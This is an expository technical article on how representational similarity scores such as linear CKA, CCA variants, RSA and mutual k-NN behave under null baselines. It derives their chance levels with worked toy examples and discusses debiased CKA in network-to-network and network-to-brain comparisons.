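# Null baselines for representational similarity and universality claims

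## What similarity scores measure and what a universality claim asserts

At each layer, a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit in the layer. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with activations that look very different when compared unit by unit, even after training on the same data, because nothing in training fixes which unit does which job. To find out whether the two networks have still learned the same thing, researchers compute a similarity score, a single number that usually reaches 1 for a perfect match.

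Neuroscientists and psychologists also compare representations between brains, between people, and between brains and machines. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, and lists several other names for it from different fields. In machine learning, high similarity scores often serve as evidence for universality, the claim that separately trained models learn the same features, or at least arrange inputs in the same way. If that is true, much of what researchers learn by studying one model's internals should carry over to others. Whether a given score supports the claim depends on what the score measures and how high it would be if the claim were false.

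### Two models and four inputs

Suppose two models, A and B, receive the same *n* inputs. The activations at one layer of each model form a representation matrix, *X* for A and *Y* for B, with one row per input and one column per unit. Row *i* of *X* and row *i* of *Y* belong to the same input (or to an image and its caption, when one model reads text). The columns are not paired, and the two matrices may differ in width. Researchers usually subtract each column's mean before scoring, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs. The formulas below assume this centering.

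A toy case is small enough to score by hand. The inputs are a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, and each model has two units.

| Input | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| car | −2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| truck | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Unit 1 separates animals from vehicles in both models. Unit 2 groups the cat with the car in model A and with the truck in model B, and the two versions of unit 2 have zero correlation over the four inputs. The models therefore share only the coarse distinction between animals and vehicles.

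### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought centered kernel alignment (CKA) to the comparison of networks. Their idea was to stop matching units and to compare the models' opinions of pairs of inputs, so to speak: for each model, compute how similar every input is to every other, then see whether the two tables of similarities match. Linear CKA measures the similarity of two inputs by their inner product (multiply unit by unit, then add). In model A, cat and dog get 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3, cat and car get −3, and cat and truck get −5. In model B the same three pairs get 3, −5 and −3. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as one long vector, and an algebraic identity allows a shortcut through the columns:

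$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator is the sum of the squared inner products of each column of *X* with each column of *Y*. The inner product of the two category units is 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 and the other three are 0, so the numerator is 16² = 256. Within model A, the columns have inner products of 16 and 4 with themselves and 0 with each other, so $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F$ is √(16² + 4²) = √272. $\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F$ is also √272 for model B, so the score is 256/272, or 0.94.

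CKA is very high here even though the two models share only one of their two distinctions. This is because CKA weights each direction in activation space by its variance, and the category carries 80% of the variance. Shrinking the category unit from ±2 to ±1 in both models lowers CKA to 0.50, and stretching it to ±3 raises CKA to 0.99, although the models share the same distinction in all three cases.

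Rotating or reflecting a model's activations, which includes reordering its units, does not change linear CKA. Neither does multiplying all activations by one constant, or adding a constant to a unit, since centering removes the added constant. Stretching a single direction does change the score, as the example shows.

Statisticians have had this score since the 1970s, when Yves Escoufier introduced it as the RV coefficient. The two scores are identical on centered data. Statisticians had already worked out how RV behaves on unrelated data, but Josse and Holmes (2013) remark in *Tests of independence and Beyond* that the later literature on kernel-based coefficients seems to have overlooked the older one. They also point out that RV is the square of the ordinary correlation when each side has one column. A CKA of 0.25 between two single units therefore corresponds to a correlation of magnitude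 0.5.

### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is older still. One looks for the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. Then one looks for the next best pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the sum already taken from its own model, and goes on until the narrower layer, with *p* units, has no more directions to offer. The usual summary is the mean:

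$$\mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

In the toy case ρ₁ is 1 (the category) and ρ₂ is 0, so the score is 0.50. Stretching the category unit doesn't change the score, because no invertible linear map of either model's activations can change it. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) wanted this property in *SVCCA*, which allows comparison between layers and networks with no natural alignment. The argument for it is that a network's next layer could undo any such map, so the map makes no difference to what the network computes.

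Kornblith and colleagues disagreed for two reasons. First, training by gradient descent depends on scale, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, so a score that discards variance discards something the networks share. Second, they proved that any score with this invariance gives the same value for every full-rank representation once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. In the example with four inputs, centered columns can vary in only three dimensions. If each model has a third unit that is not a linear combination of its first two, each model fills all three dimensions, so CCA is exactly 1 whatever the activations are.

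SVCCA, the score of Raghu and colleagues, adds a step before CCA. Keep only the highest-variance directions of each matrix, enough to account for 99% of the variance, and call the results *X′* and *Y′*:

$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{CCA}(X',Y')$$

SVCCA drops low-variance directions on the assumption that they are mostly noise. Rotation, uniform scaling and shifts don't change the SVCCA score, but a general linear map can change which directions SVCCA keeps. On the toy data it keeps both directions, and the score is 0.50. If the category unit took values of ±10, the second direction would hold just under 1% of the variance, so SVCCA would drop it and the score would rise to 1.

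Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut with weights. In projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a correlation counts for more if its direction accounts for more of model A's activations:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\rvert$$

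Here $h_i$ is the *i*-th weighted sum of A's units, rescaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the *j*-th column of *X*. The toy weights are 4 and 2, which gives 0.67. Since the weights come from only one model, swapping A and B can change the score.

For the same reason, PWCCA is unchanged by any invertible linear map of model B, but a rotation of model A can change it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, lists PWCCA as sensitive even to the order of the units. This looks like a mistake, because the weight is a sum over units, which does not depend on their order. The score can also depend on the implementation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) follows the reference implementation of Morcos and colleagues and computes each weight from the absolute values of $h_i$ over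 the inputs. On the four inputs, that version gives 0.50.

### Distances and neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience in 2008. List the distance between every pair of inputs in model A, do the same in model B, and correlate the two lists, usually by rank:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_{\text{rank}}(d_X,\,d_Y)$$

With Euclidean distance, the RSA score does not change under rotation, uniform scaling, shifts, or any other transformation that keeps all the distances in the same order. The original version of RSA instead used one minus the correlation between two inputs' activation patterns as the distance, and with that choice a rotation can change the score. A description of an RSA analysis is therefore incomplete unless it names the distance used. On the toy data, the score with Euclidean distance is 0.50.

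Procrustes distance is the most literal of the comparisons. Rotate and reflect model B until it lies as close to model A as it can, and measure what is left:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F,\qquad Q\ \text{a rotation or reflection}$$

A distance of zero means a perfect match. Rotating a model doesn't change this distance, and neither does shifting it once the columns are centered. Rescaling one model can change it, unless both matrices are first scaled to the same overall size. The toy models are √8, or 2.83, apart. Gröger and colleagues convert the distance to a similarity by dividing it by the size of *Y* and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.37.

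Mutual k-NN drops distances altogether and keeps only who is near whom. For each input *i*, find its *k* nearest neighbours in each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and average the share they have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Huh, Cheung and colleagues popularized this score for comparing vision models with language models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). Any change that preserves the neighbour sets leaves the score the same, but the score depends a good deal on *k*. In the toy case, every animal's nearest neighbour is the other animal, and likewise for the vehicles, so the score is 1 at *k* = 1. It falls to 0.50 at *k* = 2 and returns to 1 at *k* = 3, because every other input is then a neighbour. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) also notes that in large collections the score converges to 1 as *k* approaches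 the size of the whole set.

| Score | Toy value | Changes to the activations that leave it unmoved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.94 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift |
| CCA (mean) | 0.50 | any invertible linear map, shift |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift |
| PWCCA | 0.67 | model A: reordering units, uniform scaling, shift; model B: any invertible linear map, shift |
| RSA (Euclidean, by rank) | 0.50 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift, anything that keeps the order of distances |
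| Procrustes, as a similarity | 0.37 | rotation, shift |
| Mutual k-NN (Euclidean) | 1.00 at *k* = 1, 0.50 at *k* = 2 | rotation, uniform scaling, shift, anything that keeps neighbour sets |

The same two small tables of numbers thus give scores ranging from 0.37 to 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain part of this spread in *From Plato to Aristotle*. If two models have the same distances between all inputs, they also have the same order of distances, and if they have the same order, they have the same nearest neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse, so a pair of models can pass a test on neighbours and fail one on distances. Shi and colleagues argue that several published disagreements about whether models converge arose because researchers tested criteria of different strength.

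### Null, chance level, p-value and effect size

To judge whether a similarity score of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1 is high, we need to know what score unrelated models would get. That requires defining "unrelated". Such a definition is called a null, and it specifies one way for the data to lack the relationship in question.

The simplest null for two representation matrices is that the pairing of their rows is arbitrary. To see what it implies, keep *X* as it is, shuffle the rows of *Y*, and compute the score again. Model B's activations are all still there, but the row for "cat" may now hold what model B produced for the truck. This is row permutation. Four rows allow 24 orders, counting the original one, so the toy case can be worked out completely:

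| CKA after shuffling | Number of orders (of 24) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.94 | 4 |
| 0.47 | 4 |
| 0.24 | 8 |
| 0.06 | 4 |

The average is 0.49. That is the chance level, the score to expect under this null, and it is nowhere near zero.

The p-value is the share of the null's scores that are at least as high as the observed one. Eight of the 24 orders score 0.94 or more, so p is 8/24, or 0.33. Since a third of all random pairings do at least as well as the real one, the score of 0.94 is no evidence of a relationship. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value of 0.05 or less. With these four inputs, even a perfect score of 1 would not meet that threshold, because four of the 24 orders reach it, which gives a p-value of 0.17. Realistic numbers of inputs have too many orders to try them all, so researchers draw *K* random shuffles instead. Gröger and colleagues then compute p as (1 +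 the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the observed score) / (*K* + 1).

A p-value of 0.01 means that the null would produce a score this high about one time in a hundred. People often misread it as a 1% chance that the models are unrelated. A small p-value also doesn't imply strong similarity, because with thousands of inputs, a weak but real resemblance can give a very small p-value. This is why Josse and Holmes write that significance is "not informative enough" in practice.

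How strong the resemblance is, as opposed to how sure one can be that it exists, is a matter of effect size. The calibrated score of Gröger and colleagues is one such measure. Let *s* be the observed score and τ the upper edge of the null distribution, typically the value that only 5% of null scores exceed. For a score with a maximum of 1,

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

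Suppose one pair of models scores 0.70 where τ is 0.60, and another scores 0.40 where τ is 0.05. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.37, so the pair with the lower raw score has the larger share of the possible similarity above chance.

### Five claims and their nulls

Row permutation is only one possible null, and it tests only one claim. Papers on universality cite high similarity scores as evidence for at least five different claims, often without specifying which.

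The weakest claim is that the two representations are related at all. Row permutation tests this claim. In practice, the test is easy for two image models to pass, because both receive the same pixels and even a network with random weights preserves some of their information.

A stronger claim is that the models agree more than their architecture and inputs explain, which is what most people mean when they say that two networks learned the same thing. Row permutation cannot test this claim because shuffling removes the effects of both shared inputs and shared learning. The null has to keep the inputs paired but remove the learning, for instance by giving one or both networks random weights. Kornblith and colleagues made this kind of comparison using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They found that representations in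 the early layers were similar across the two datasets but much less similar to those of untrained networks, which is better evidence of learning than any p-value from shuffled rows.

Another claim is that models agree beyond coarse categories. The toy models do not, despite their CKA of 0.94. A suitable null shuffles rows only within a category, so that animals trade places with animals and vehicles with vehicles. Of the four such orders, two give a CKA of 0.94 and two give 1, so the chance level is 0.97, which is above the observed score. Real networks may have the same problem. When Kornblith and colleagues examined which directions two CIFAR-10 networks had in common, the shared part of the next-to-last layer had about 10 dimensions, the number of classes in the data, so much of the agreement at that layer may be agreement about the labels.

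Some researchers go further and claim that individual features match, so that a unit in one model has a counterpart in the other. Most of the scores above cannot test this claim. If model A is rotated by 45 degrees, its units become mixtures of category and the second distinction, and none is a pure animal detector, yet the CKA between the original and the rotated version is 1. Raghu and colleagues show the same thing in a small trained example, where the most active neurons of two networks look quite different but the directions that SVCCA aligns are almost identical. Supporting a claim about features requires matching individual units, and earlier attempts gave mixed results. Kornblith and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which the largest matching groups of neurons in intermediate layers were very small. Huh and colleagues cite the "Rosetta Neurons" of 2023, which are units that respond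 to the same patterns across a range of vision models. The null must also account for the search for matches, because the best partner for a unit among thousands of candidates will correlate with it fairly well even if the models share no features.

The last claim is that agreement grows with capability. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five image networks of increasing width and found that wider networks ended up more alike. Across pairs, test accuracy and CCA distance had a correlation of −0.96. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more tasks were more alike, then extended the comparison to language models. From this they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

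A p-value for a single pair of models cannot show that similarity grows with capability, because every pair could be related without any such growth. The appropriate null is the trend that would appear if only the measurement changed with capability. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and Gröger and colleagues show that both can raise raw scores even when the models share nothing. Width raises the chance level of scores such as CKA, and depth gives more pairs of layers from which to pick the best. Morcos and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2018 and compared 128 random filters from each network's final layer, regardless of its width.

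## How high unrelated activations score, and how to correct the estimate

After row shuffling, the toy models still had an average CKA of 0.49 on only four inputs. Even a thousand inputs can be too few. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 inputs to compare language models, the widest of which have 8,192 units per layer. Two layers of that width containing independent random numbers would have a linear CKA of about 0.89. Other scores have different chance levels, and for most of them a few lines of algebra show how the level depends on width and the number of inputs.

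### The chance level of linear CKA

If two units, one from each model, are unrelated and each has variance 1, their sample covariance over *n* inputs is zero on average but usually lands a little above or below zero. CKA adds up the squares of these covariances, so the positive and negative deviations accumulate instead of cancelling.

To find the average square, call the first unit's centered values $x_i$ and the second unit's values $y_i$. The covariance is $\sum_i x_i y_i/(n-1)$. Hold the $x_i$ fixed. The $y_i$ are independent with variance 1, so the sum has variance $\sum_i x_i^2$, which averages *n* − 1. Dividing by (*n* − 1)² leaves 1/(*n* − 1). Two layers with $d_x$ and $d_y$ units contain $d_x d_y$ such pairs, which gives the expected total that Gröger and colleagues prove:

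$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},\qquad C=\frac{X^\top Y}{n-1}$$

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units on each side, the squared covariances average less than 0.001 each, but there are more than a million of them, so they add up to about 1,025.

CKA divides this total by the corresponding totals within each model. A layer of *d* independent units contributes *d* from the units' own variances, plus roughly *d*²/*n* from chance covariances between different units. For two layers of equal width, the ratio is therefore about (*d*²/*n*)/(*d* + *d*²/*n*), which simplifies to *d*/(*d* + *n*).

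Biologists met this problem before machine learning researchers did, because a study of gene activity may have a few dozen samples and thousands of columns. As Yao, Zhang and Zou (2020), in *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations*, recount, the RV coefficient (the older name for linear CKA) came out high in almost every comparison in one such study. Smilde, Kiers and colleagues, in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data* (2009), worked out the value for matrices of independent standard normal numbers:

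$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d_x d_y}{\sqrt{\left(d_x^2+(n+1)d_x\right)\left(d_y^2+(n+1)d_y\right)}}$$

For equal widths this is *d*/(*d* + *n* + 1). Centering the columns turns *n* + 1 into *n*, which makes no practical difference. The chance level is 0.16 when there are 0.19 units per input, 0.50 when there are as many units as inputs, and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. The ratios 0.19 and 8 are the two ends of the range in the vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues compared. If only one layer gets wider while the other stays at *n* units, the chance level rises toward a limit of about 0.71, because the narrower layer still contributes a factor of 1/√2.

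Real units are not independent, and this lowers the chance level. What counts is how many directions the variance effectively occupies. Let λᵢ be the variance of the representation matrix along its *i*-th principal direction, and define the participation ratio

$$\beta=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, β is 10. If one direction holds nearly all of it, β is close to 1. Shuffling rows leaves the denominator of CKA alone, and the numerator averages the product of the two models' total variances, suitably scaled, over *n* − 1. So the chance level under row permutation is exactly

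$$\frac{\sqrt{\beta_X\,\beta_Y}}{n-1}$$

In the toy case, β is 20²/272 = 1.47 for both models, and 1.47/3 is 0.49, the average over all 24 orders. Statisticians had worked out this and other results for the RV coefficient long before CKA. The calculation takes one line of code, so anyone who reports a raw CKA score could print this average beside it.

The formula also shows how many inputs are needed to keep the chance level low. For two layers of 4,096 independent units, bringing it below 0.05 takes about 19 inputs per unit, or 78,000 in all. If the variance of each layer effectively occupies 50 directions, 950 inputs are enough. CKA values computed on different numbers of inputs are not comparable without a correction. *Resampling-Based Approaches to Study Variation in Morphological Modularity* (2013) demonstrated the effect of sample size on real measurements of body shape. The average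 RV coefficient rose as the samples drawn from the same data got smaller, most steeply below 100 specimens.

### Width also inflates the score of related models

The problem remains even when two models do share something. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers of *d* units in which every unit of one model has a partner in the other with correlation ρ, and is otherwise independent. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA would be ρ². They prove that with a fixed number of inputs, it approaches 1 as *d* grows, whatever ρ is.

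The similarity between two different inputs is a sum over many units of positive and negative products that mostly cancel, while the similarity of an input to itself is a sum of squares, which add up. As *d* grows, both models' tables of similarities therefore approach the same table, with one large constant on the diagonal and negligible values elsewhere (apart from the effect of centering).

For widths in between, the same bookkeeping as before gives a simple approximation. Writing *c* for the chance level *d*/(*d* + *n*),

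$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]\approx c+(1-c)\,\rho^2$$

If ρ² is 0.25, the raw score will be about 0.37 at 0.19 units per input, 0.63 at one unit per input and 0.92 at eight. A plot of CKA against model size would then show an upward trend even if all the models had the same true similarity. In this simple setting, subtracting *c*, the mean of the null distribution, and dividing by 1 − *c* removes the inflation. The calibrated score uses the same idea but subtracts the upper edge of the null distribution instead of its mean.

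Gröger and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained networks. They compared pairs of vision models from two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, on the same 1,024 images. Within each family, the models differ in width but share their training data and objective. The upper edge of the null distribution rose with the combined width of the pair, with a correlation of 0.88. So the chance level depends on width in real networks, but it is harder to tell how much of any one pair's score is inflation, because nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks.

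Kornblith and colleagues trained image networks of increasing width and found that CKA between networks approached 1 with width, a result often cited in favour of universality. Some of that rise may reflect greater similarity between the networks, as may the similar trend that Morcos and colleagues found with CCA. But the raw score would have risen somewhat even if the networks had not become more similar, so a comparison across widths needs an estimate that removes this part of the rise.

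### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA ignores variance, so its chance level depends on the full width of a layer and not on the effective number of directions. A centered column of activations is a vector in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. The units of model A span a subspace of $d_x$ dimensions in it, and the units of model B one of $d_y$ dimensions. To get the sum of the squared canonical correlations, take $d_x$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 in A's subspace, project each onto B's subspace, and add up the squared lengths of the projections. If the models are unrelated, B's subspace captures on average a share $d_y/(n-1)$ of each vector. The sum is $d_x d_y/(n-1)$, the same expression as before. Dividing by the number of correlations, which is the smaller of the two widths, gives for equal widths

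$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i^2\right]=\frac{d}{n-1}$$

The mean correlation is higher than the mean squared correlation. With 192 units and 1,024 inputs, the mean square is 0.19, and the mean correlation can be between 0.19 and 0.43. In the toy case, the expected value is 2/3 for both versions, so the toy models' CCA of 0.50 is below chance.

When *d* reaches *n* − 1, the formula gives 1, and from there on CCA is useless, like every other score that invertible linear maps leave unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues prove this by taking two matrices *X* and *Y* with *n* linearly independent rows and at least *n* columns, and adding rows to each until it is square and invertible. Multiplying the inverse of the enlarged *X* by the enlarged *Y* gives an invertible matrix *A* with *XA* = *Y*. A score that such maps leave unchanged therefore cannot distinguish *X* from *Y*, even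 if one comes from a trained network and the other from a random number generator. Centering removes one dimension, so in practice the limit is *n* − 1. Only one of the two layers has to be this wide. If model B's units span the whole space, every direction in model A has a perfect match in B, and all of A's correlations are 1 however narrow A is.

In simulations with independent data, Gröger and colleagues find that mean CCA peaks when *d* is near *n* and then falls roughly as *n*/*d*. The apparent contradiction with the result above comes only from the divisor used to average the correlations. Above the limit, *n* − 1 correlations equal 1 and no further directions exist. Kornblith and colleagues divide the sum of the correlations by the width of the narrower layer, which counts the missing ones as zeros and gives (*n* − 1)/*d*. The written definition by Gröger and colleagues divides by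 the rank, the number of directions that exist, and would give 1 at every width above the limit. With four inputs and eight units per model, the first convention gives 3/8 and the second gives 1. Neither value depends on the activations, so the falling curve doesn't show that CCA becomes informative again at large widths. PWCCA stays near its maximum because it takes a weighted average of the same perfect correlations and gives no weight to missing directions.

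SVCCA reduces the width before computing correlations. If it keeps 20 directions per model, the expected mean squared correlation with 1,024 inputs is 20/1,023, or about 0.02, however wide the layers were. Gröger and colleagues found that width had little effect on SVCCA, which they attribute to projecting onto a fixed low-dimensional subspace. Under the original 99% rule, however, the number of directions depends on the data. On independent noise with many more inputs than units, the rule keeps nearly all the directions and the chance level barely changes. On a real layer whose variance is concentrated in a few directions, it may remove most of the inflation. Readers therefore need to know how many directions were kept to interpret an SVCCA score. Truncation can also discard useful directions. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on small CIFAR-10 networks, and SVCCA failed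 to identify corresponding layers across networks at any of them.

### Nearest neighbours and ranked distances

The chance level of mutual k-NN is the easiest to derive. Each input has *n* − 1 possible neighbours, and model A picks *k* of them. If model B is unrelated, each of its *k* picks falls among A's with probability *k*/(*n* − 1). The expected overlap is *k*²/(*n* − 1) inputs, and dividing by *k* gives

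$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mKNN}]=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

The chance level of mutual k-NN depends on *k* and *n*, but not on layer width. The researcher chooses *k* and *n*, whereas the width comes with the model, so mutual k-NN is much easier to compare across models. The chance level is 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, but it can be much higher. The toy models scored 0.50 at *k* = 2, where the chance level is 2/3, and got a perfect score at *k* = 3, where the chance level is 1.

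RSA does better still, because its chance level is zero for any width and any number of inputs. It correlates two lists of distances between inputs, and a correlation first subtracts each list's mean, so the scores average to exactly zero over all row permutations. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, only RSA, SVCCA and the neighbour-based scores did not drift with width. The other scores did, including Procrustes similarity.

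| Units per layer, with 1,024 inputs | Linear CKA | Mean squared CCA | Mutual k-NN, *k* = 10 | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.12 or 1.00, by convention | 0.01 | 0 |

The CKA column assumes independent units of equal variance, so it is closer to a worst case than to a prediction for real layers. Even when the average chance score is zero, individual shuffles scatter around it, so a positive score can arise by chance. Judging a particular score therefore requires the whole null distribution, usually from a permutation test.

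### Removing the diagonal

Nearly all of CKA's bias comes from comparing each input with itself, which RSA never does. Let *K* and *L* be the two models' tables of inner products between the inputs' activation vectors. The numerator of CKA is the sum of $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ over all pairs of inputs, including the *n* cases in which *i* = *j*. Off-diagonal entries can be positive or negative, and for unrelated models their products mostly cancel. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of an activation vector, which is never negative, so the diagonal products always push the score up.

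On the toy data, the shuffled numerator averages 133, of which 100 comes from the diagonal and 33 from centering. Subtracting a mean computed from the same inputs makes each row of the table add up to zero, so the off-diagonal entries are negative on average in both models, and the product of two negative averages is positive. In general, the contribution from centering is 1/*n* of the total.

Smilde and colleagues proposed the simplest remedy, the modified RV coefficient, which sets both diagonals to zero and then computes the score as usual. That removes all but the small part due to centering. Debiased CKA removes that part too. It replaces the numerator, and both factors in the denominator, with an unbiased estimate of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the name for CKA's numerator before normalization. Le Song and colleagues derived the estimate, and Kornblith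 and colleagues adopted it in an updated version of their paper:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i\neq j}K_{ij}L_{ij}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i\,l_i+\frac{k\,l}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

Here *K* and *L* are computed from the activations as they are, centered or not, with their diagonals set to zero. $k_i$ is the sum of row *i* of *K*, *k* is the sum of all its entries, and $l_i$ and *l* are the same sums for *L*.

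The first term measures whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are similar in the other. Some of that agreement may come from individual inputs, because an input with unusually large activations may have large inner products with all the others in both models. The second term removes this effect by subtracting the agreement between row totals. This subtracts the overall level of similarity twice, so the third term adds it back once. Centering does the same three steps in ordinary CKA.

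The divisors correct for another kind of double counting. The second term is meant to compare the pair (*i*, *j*) with the pair (*i*, *m*) for three different inputs, and the third to compare two pairs with no input in common. The plain sums also include cases where *j* and *m* are the same input, or where the pairs overlap. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula above by writing out the averages over different inputs and collecting the remaining terms. The formula needs at least four inputs, because the factor *n* − 3 would otherwise be zero or negative.

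The toy data have exactly four inputs. The three terms are 156, −100 and 67, which sum to 123. Comparing model A with itself gives 172 − 100 + 67 = 139, and comparing model B with itself gives the same. Debiased CKA is therefore 123/139, or about 0.88, compared with 0.94 for ordinary CKA. Debiasing lowers the chance level from 0.49 to zero.

The p-value is still 0.33, because eight of the 24 orders give a debiased CKA of at least 0.88. Scores across the orders range from −0.85 to 1. Debiasing shifts the null distribution so that it averages zero but does not narrow it, so with few inputs a high debiased score can easily arise by chance. The ratio is also still slightly biased, as Chun and colleagues point out, because its unbiased numerator is divided by an estimate. Debiased scores can be negative, which means only that the models agree less than expected by chance.

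Debiased CKA works well with realistic numbers of inputs. On simulated data with 1,024 inputs, Gröger and colleagues found that it agreed closely with their permutation-based calibration, both with and without a shared signal. Debiased CKA takes much less computation, but calibration also works for scores that have no known correction formula.

### Network layers against brain recordings

The bias can decide the outcome of a study, and the clearest demonstration comes from neuroscience, where inputs are expensive and recordings are wide. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, began with random numbers. They fixed one matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and compared it with others of 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA climbed with the number of columns. By the formula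 of Smilde and colleagues it should go from 0.07 to 0.71. Debiased CKA and the modified RV coefficient showed no similarity at any width. (The paper's abstract has random data driving ordinary CKA to its maximum. That takes two wide matrices, and this experiment had only one that grew.)

Murphy and colleagues then tested two image networks, ResNet18 (a standard network with 18 layers) and CORnet-S (modelled on the stages of the primate visual system). They used brain data from the public THINGS recordings. Three people had viewed 720 kinds of object during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Another three had viewed 1,854 kinds during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. Murphy and colleagues gave the networks one image of each kind and compared every layer with three versions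 of the brain data: the recordings in their original order, the recordings with their rows shuffled, and random numbers in place of the recordings.

Ordinary CKA was high for the random numbers at every layer of both networks. For the real fMRI recordings, it was only slightly higher in the original order than after shuffling, and for MEG the two orders scored the same. Without the shuffled control, both networks would have seemed to resemble the brain, and the resemblance would have seemed to grow from layer to layer. Debiased CKA was zero for the random and shuffled data. For the recordings in their original order, it was slightly positive for fMRI and zero for MEG.

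The debiased scores also recovered a pattern that earlier studies had found by other means, in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later layers. Murphy and colleagues also shuffled a growing share of the rows. The score for the primary visual cortex (V1) fell gradually, as it should if the similarity depends on how the images are paired. The score for a later region, the left parahippocampal place area, showed no similarity before shuffling and did not change.

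Region size alone could have produced a false ranking. V1 averaged 997 voxels per person, and the left fusiform face area averaged 112. For independent noise of those sizes and 720 images, the formula of Smilde and colleagues gives V1 a chance level about twice that of the face area, regardless of which network layer they are compared with.

Murphy and colleagues found that shuffled recordings and random numbers scored differently, and they suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure of neural data, such as the typical look of an fMRI response. They add that random numbers with the mean and spread of each real voxel scored no differently from plain random numbers. Their explanation seems to me to go further than the evidence, because the participation ratio explains both results without any such sensitivity. Real voxels correlate with one another, so their variance occupies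 fewer directions and the chance level is lower. Random numbers drawn separately for each voxel lack those correlations, even if every mean and spread is right.

### Too few units

Debiased CKA can also underestimate similarity. An electrode array records a few hundred neurons out of millions, but researchers usually want to compare whole populations. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is too low on average in this situation.

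The cause is a repeat of the diagonal problem, with units in place of inputs. The numerator of CKA combines the units of one population with those of another. Each factor in the denominator combines a population with itself, so every recorded unit also meets itself, and these terms are always positive. In the full population they would hardly matter, but in a small sample they make the denominator too large. If the units have equal variance, the expected score is approximately

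$$\mathrm{CKA}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded units and γ is the participation ratio of the full population over all possible inputs. Take two populations with identical representations and a γ of 300, and record 200 units from each. Debiased CKA will be about 0.40, although the true value is 1. More inputs will not help.

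The estimator that Chun and colleagues propose leaves out the terms that pair a unit with itself, as well as those that pair an input with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys, each with about a thousand electrodes across the visual areas V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). First they split the electrodes within one area of one animal into two random groups, which should give a score of 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were far below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes. The new estimator was close to 1 even with very few electrodes.

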